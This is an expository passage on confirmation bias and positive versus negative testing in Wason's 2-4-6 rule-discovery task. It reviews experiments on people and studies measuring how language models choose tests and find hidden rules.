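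The hypotheses that remain possible after 2-4-6 is found to fit the rule resemble one another. If hypotheses were independent, learning that 2-4-6 fits would not help predict whether 6-8-10 does. Here are eight of the remaining hypotheses, with the share of triples each covers among the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and its predictions for three further triples.

| Hypothesis | Share of triples | 6-8-10 | 1-3-5 | 2-4-7 |
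|---|---|---|---|---|
| increasing by 2 | 0.01% | yes | yes | no |
| consecutive even numbers, ascending | 0.005% | yes | no | no |
| three even numbers | 12.5% | yes | no | no |
| even numbers in increasing order | 2.0% | yes | no | no |
| equal steps, up or down | 0.5% | yes | yes | no |
| increasing numbers | 16.2% | yes | yes | yes |
| the last number is the largest | 32.8% | yes | yes | yes |
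| the third number is the sum of the first two | 0.5% | no | no | no |

All eight hypotheses are sparse, covering about 8% of triples on average. But seven of them predict a yes for 6-8-10, so the yes that Wason would give eliminates only one. The test is weak because too many hypotheses predict a yes, rather than too few. If the eight are equally likely, the expected information gain is 0.54 bits for 6-8-10, 0.81 bits for 2-4-7, and 1 bit for 1-3-5, for which half the hypotheses predict a yes.

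The first triple that Wason's 19-year-old student tried, 1-3-5, is a positive test for someone whose hypothesis is "increasing by 2". No other triple would have been a better first test of the hypotheses on this list. The answer, yes, left four of them: increasing by 2, equal steps, increasing numbers, and the last number being the largest. Her next two triples, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103, fit all four, so neither could rule any out. The negative test 2-4-7 would have ruled out two, whether the answer was yes or no.

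## Experiments on people and language models

A student who believes the rule is "increasing by 2" may write 2-4-7 to test a second rule, without trying to refute the first. In 1980 the psychologist Ryan Tweney and his colleagues gave participants two rules to discover. They said every triple was either DAX or MED, and offered 2-4-6 as an example of DAX. DAX covered all increasing triples and MED everything else, so the answers "DAX" and "MED" carried the same information as Wason's yes and no.

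Wording the task as a search for two rules instead of one raises the share of people who solve it from about 20% to more than 60%, according to *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task* (Gale and Ball, 2006). Yet Klayman and Ha point out that Tweney's participants made even fewer negative tests than usual on the two-rule version. The participants treated the two rules, DAX and MED, as separate hypotheses and ran positive tests on each.

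Suppose a participant thinks that DAX triples go up in equal steps and MED triples go up in unequal steps. She writes 2-4-7 to test her MED rule, expecting to hear MED, but hears DAX. The answer refutes both rules, because the triple is a positive test of the MED rule and also a negative test of the DAX rule.

Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, argued that people often do something similar without a second label. Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers" temporarily supposes that it is "odd numbers" and tries 3-5-7. If the experimenter says yes, "even numbers" is wrong. An experimenter who sees only that the triple fits "odd numbers" may conclude that the person is trying to confirm that rule.

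### Why a second rule helps

One proposed explanation for why people do better when looking for two rules was that "does not fit" sounds like a failure, while MED sounds like a category worth investigating. Gale and Ball tested this in 2006 by giving one two-rule group the labels DAX and MED and another the labels "fits" and "does not fit". Both groups did better than people looking for a single rule, so the new names don't explain the improvement.

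Another explanation was that people do better with two rules to find because they write more triples. More triples do seem to help. In a 1989 experiment, Klayman and Ha asked participants for their best guess after 6, 12 and 18 triples, and more of them had the right rule at each successive stage. But Gale and Ball (2005), in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, cite two studies in which people with two rules to find still did better when everyone wrote the same number of triples.

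A third explanation, from Wharton, Cheng and Wickens, is that the rules are complementary, so a positive test of one can expose a mistake in the other, as in the 2-4-7 example. However, Vallee-Tourangeau and New report that the advantage remained when experimenters told participants that a triple could be DAX, MED or neither. This is a problem for the idea that people must think of the rules as opposites, but less of a problem for the simpler idea that testing a guess about MED takes people outside their guess about DAX, which can happen even with a third category.

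Gale and Ball also found in their 2006 data that people with two rules to find were more likely to write at least one descending triple, such as 6-4-2, and that this accounted for their greater success. They suggest that a descending triple gives people something to contrast with 2-4-6, which draws their attention to the order of the numbers.

The 2005 experiment tested this idea by giving some participants a descending triple as a contrast. All 43 participants had to find two rules, called DAX and MED. They saw 2-4-6 as an example of DAX and wrote exactly ten triples before making one guess. As an example of MED, 23 participants saw 6-4-2 and the other 20 saw 4-4-4. The DAX rule was found by 17 of the first group (74%) and four of the second (20%). Everyone who found it had written at least one descending triple.

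This result does not fit easily with the view that success comes from falsification. Someone who believes "increasing by 2" would expect 6-4-2 to be MED, so the example helps her by suggesting a better hypothesis, not by refuting the one she has. Between them, the 21 people who found the rule wrote only about 15 triples that increased in unequal steps, so at least six of them wrote none. Those six had no evidence against "increasing in equal steps" and made the better guess.

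The contrasting example has to differ from 2-4-6 only in direction. Gale and Ball later used 9-8-1 as the MED example, which is also descending but differs from 2-4-6 in other ways, and only about 34% of participants succeeded. That figure comes from *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, which also reports a new 2025 experiment with 180 people on the standard task. One group learned to list the properties of the first triple, write down the opposite of each, and build new triples from the opposites. A second group only listed the properties and used them, and a third had no training. When participants could make up to three announcements, 78% of the first group found the rule, compared with 38% of the second and 37% of the third.

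The group trained in opposites wrote fewer triples before each announcement than the untrained group, but more descending ones. It did not write more triples with unequal steps, so the gain again seems to come from noticing that order matters. The experiment used only Wason's rule, which the training may suit unusually well because "increasing" has an obvious opposite.

People also readily make negative tests when they have a reason to. Vallee-Tourangeau and New told 31 students that the numbers were doses of three chemicals and that 2-4-6 had killed a plague rat. They told another 31 that 2-4-6 had killed an elephant calf along with its parasite. Both groups had to find out which doses were lethal, but the second group hoped to find doses that were not. The rule was again any increasing triple. In the second group, 62% of the triples students tried fell outside the rule and 16 students found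 it, compared with 33% and eight students in the first group.

The purpose of a test also affects which cases people choose. López, Smith and Spellman (1999), in *Hypothesis Testing*, told participants that dogs have a certain gland and asked what they would check to make sure that all mammals have it, or that only mammals have it. A good choice for "all" is a mammal unlike a dog, such as a bull. A good choice for "only" is a non-mammal, such as a crocodile, which is a negative test. Participants chose well about equally often in both cases. Those who did the "only" task first also made more negative tests in a later task resembling Wason's. So the students who failed on 2-4-6 could probably understand negative tests, but were unlikely to ask whether only their triples fitted the rule when nothing in the task raised the question.

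### When hypotheses cover more cases

If people make positive tests because hypotheses usually cover few cases, they should make fewer when hypotheses cover many. Hendrickson, Navarro and Perfors tested this in *Sensitivity to hypothesis size during information search* (2016) with a game based on Battleship, in which players had to locate ships on a grid. Players could ask to see a hit (a square with a ship on it) or a miss (an empty square). Both requests are target tests in Klayman and Ha's terms.

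The value of each request depends on how much of the grid the ships cover. If they cover a tenth, a random hit rules out roughly nine-tenths of the possible arrangements at the start of the game, and a random miss rules out about a tenth. If they cover nine-tenths, these figures are reversed. Players asked for fewer hits when the ships were larger, and with large ships they asked for misses more often than hits.

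Hendrickson, Perfors and Navarro (2014), in *Adaptive information source selection during hypothesis testing*, used a version of the game in which players could also click on a particular square. They analysed 501 people, divided into nine groups whose ships covered between 10% and 90% of a 20-by-20 grid. When players requested a hit or a miss, they chose a hit about 71% of the time if the ships covered half the grid, and this share fell by nearly six percentage points for each additional tenth the ships covered. In an earlier experiment, where players could not click on a square, the share was 61% when the ships covered half the grid, and it fell at about the same rate.

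People adjusted to how much of the grid the ships covered, but not enough. Misses become more informative than hits once ships cover more than half the grid, yet players still preferred hits beyond that point, even though this slowed them down. According to the fitted lines, they began to prefer misses only when ships covered about 68% of the grid in the earlier experiment and 87% in the later one.

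Players used the third option sensibly. They tended to click on squares where the chance of a hit was closer to even than on a random square. They also clicked on particular squares more often towards the end of a game. By then only a few similar arrangements remained, so a square where those arrangements differed was more informative than a random hit or miss. The best mixed strategy in Perfors and Navarro's simulation made a similar shift.

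In *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination*, Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues (2014) used a task in which coverage is harder to see than it is with ships on a grid. People sorted 64 drawings of plankton into those rich in an invented substance and those poor in it. They knew that 25%, 50% or 75% of the plankton were rich, and could ask for a labelled example of either kind. The 25% and 75% versions are the same problem with the labels exchanged, so someone interested only in information would ask for rich examples in one as often as for poor examples in the other.

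The most common approach in every version was to ask for equal numbers of each kind. Among the other people, more favoured the rarer kind than the more common one. Overall, 52% of requests were for rich plankton, a very small preference for positive evidence. The evidence that people adjusted their requests is weaker here than in the ship game. The adjustment was statistically significant only in rounds with near-perfect scores, and the analysis left out 121 of the 301 people who finished, mostly because they had asked for no labels or had sorted plankton against the labels they were given.

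In all these experiments, unlike Wason's, people knew or could see how many cases had the property.

### Language models whose first guess is too narrow

Researchers have since given similar tasks to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) replaced numbers with words, partly because the 2-4-6 task is very likely in models' training data. A player model is given three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and must find the category the experimenters chose. On each turn it states a hypothesis and proposes three new items, and a second copy of the same model judges whether they fit. The player has 20 turns and can announce a rule at any time.

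The experimenters drew the three items from a smaller category inside the target. In this example, the items are all vertebrates and the rule is "animals". A player that guesses "vertebrates" is in the same position as Wason's students, and only a negative test, such as beetle, ant and octopus, can show that the guess is wrong.

Twelve models each played 100 games. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of them, and only 27% of its tests were positive. GPT-OSS-120B came next with 68%. Both are reasoning models, which generate a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The best non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, found the rule in 41% of its games, and between 66% and 82% of the non-reasoning models' tests were positive. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano (12%) and Qwen3.5-9B (21%), did worse than every non-reasoning model. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2-Chat,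 so current models can probably do better than 75%.

Across the twelve models, those that used a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (rank correlation -0.78, where -1 would be a perfect reversal of order). Bertolazzi and colleagues call this share "confirmation bias", using the term only for the choice of tests. The pattern also held from game to game after they allowed for differences between models. The odds of success in a game with only positive tests were about a sixtieth of the odds in a game with no positive tests. Errors by the judging model made no clear difference.

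Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that these games were built to favour negative tests, so the correlation cannot show that positive testing is bad in general. In games where the first guess tends to be too broad, players would need positive tests, and a model that had learned always to test outside its guess might do badly.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also used a model, GPT-5-Mini, to classify how each hypothesis related to the true rule. For almost all the models, the hypothesis lay inside the target on more than half the turns. They also used the classification to count how often a test refuted the hypothesis. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate, at 59% of its tests, and Llama-4-Maverick had the lowest, at 18%. GPT-5.2-Chat, which solved the most games, ranked third, at just under 50%. Refuting hypotheses is evidently useful, but a player must also think of better ones.

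The failed games support this. When GPT-5.2-Chat failed, the share of its hypotheses that merely overlapped with the target was 27 percentage points higher than when it succeeded. Either kind of test can expose such a hypothesis, so the choice of tests is less likely to be the cause of the failures. In 92% of its failed games, the model also tried at least one rule about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". This is partly because a failed game runs to 20 turns, which gives a player more time to come up with strange ideas.

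### Changing how models test

Comparing models cannot show whether negative tests cause success, because a more capable model may be better at both choosing tests and thinking of rules. Jhaveri and colleagues changed the instructions instead. They used number triples and tested eight models. They tested three of these both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model produces intermediate reasoning, and so counted eleven models in total. Each of the eleven played 80 games of up to 45 turns, and on each turn it stated a guess and then tested a triple.

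Two of their prompts came from the experiments on people. One asked the model to pick a property of its last triple and write a new triple with the opposite property. The other was the DAX and MED version. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but these figures match the average for the six thinking setups alone. Across all eleven setups, the results in their paper average 32% without the prompts and 39% with them.

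The second rule raised success in every setup with thinking mode, for example from 34% to 58% for Qwen3-14B. Without thinking mode, it lowered average success from 19% to 13%, and Qwen3-32B fell from 33% to 10%. Keeping track of two rules may be too much for a model that has to answer immediately. The prompt about opposites raised the average without thinking mode from 19% to 25%.

For thinking models, the prompts also increased the ratio of negative to positive tests, which fits the idea that negative tests helped. Thinking mode itself lowered this ratio in the three models tested with and without it.

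| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Negative tests per positive test, without thinking | Negative tests per positive test, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B's share of negative tests fell from one in three to about one in eight, yet the model solved more games. The improvement must have come from something other than more negative tests, perhaps better hypotheses or better use of the answers. A low share of negative tests therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is reasoning badly.

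Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models on the behaviour that the prompts had produced, so that the models would show it without being prompted. The trained models made fewer positive tests and succeeded more often on a different problem, the Blicket test, in which a player works out which objects set off a machine. They also became better at correcting their own wrong answers in mathematics.

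Bertolazzi and colleagues object that this study did not track how each guess related to the true rule, so its results don't show when a negative test was the right choice. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point but follow Wason's design because, they say, their target rules are "generally broad". Some are, but breadth varies even within one of their example sets, which uses whole numbers from -99 to 100. It contains the rules "all odd" (about 12% of triples), "the middle number is the largest" (33%), "mixed signs" (75%) and "at least one multiple of 3" (70%). For the last two, negative tests would have the advantage even if the model's guess covered as many triples as the true rule, while for "all odd" positive tests would. A single ratio averaged over such rules combines games where more negative tests would help and games where they would not.
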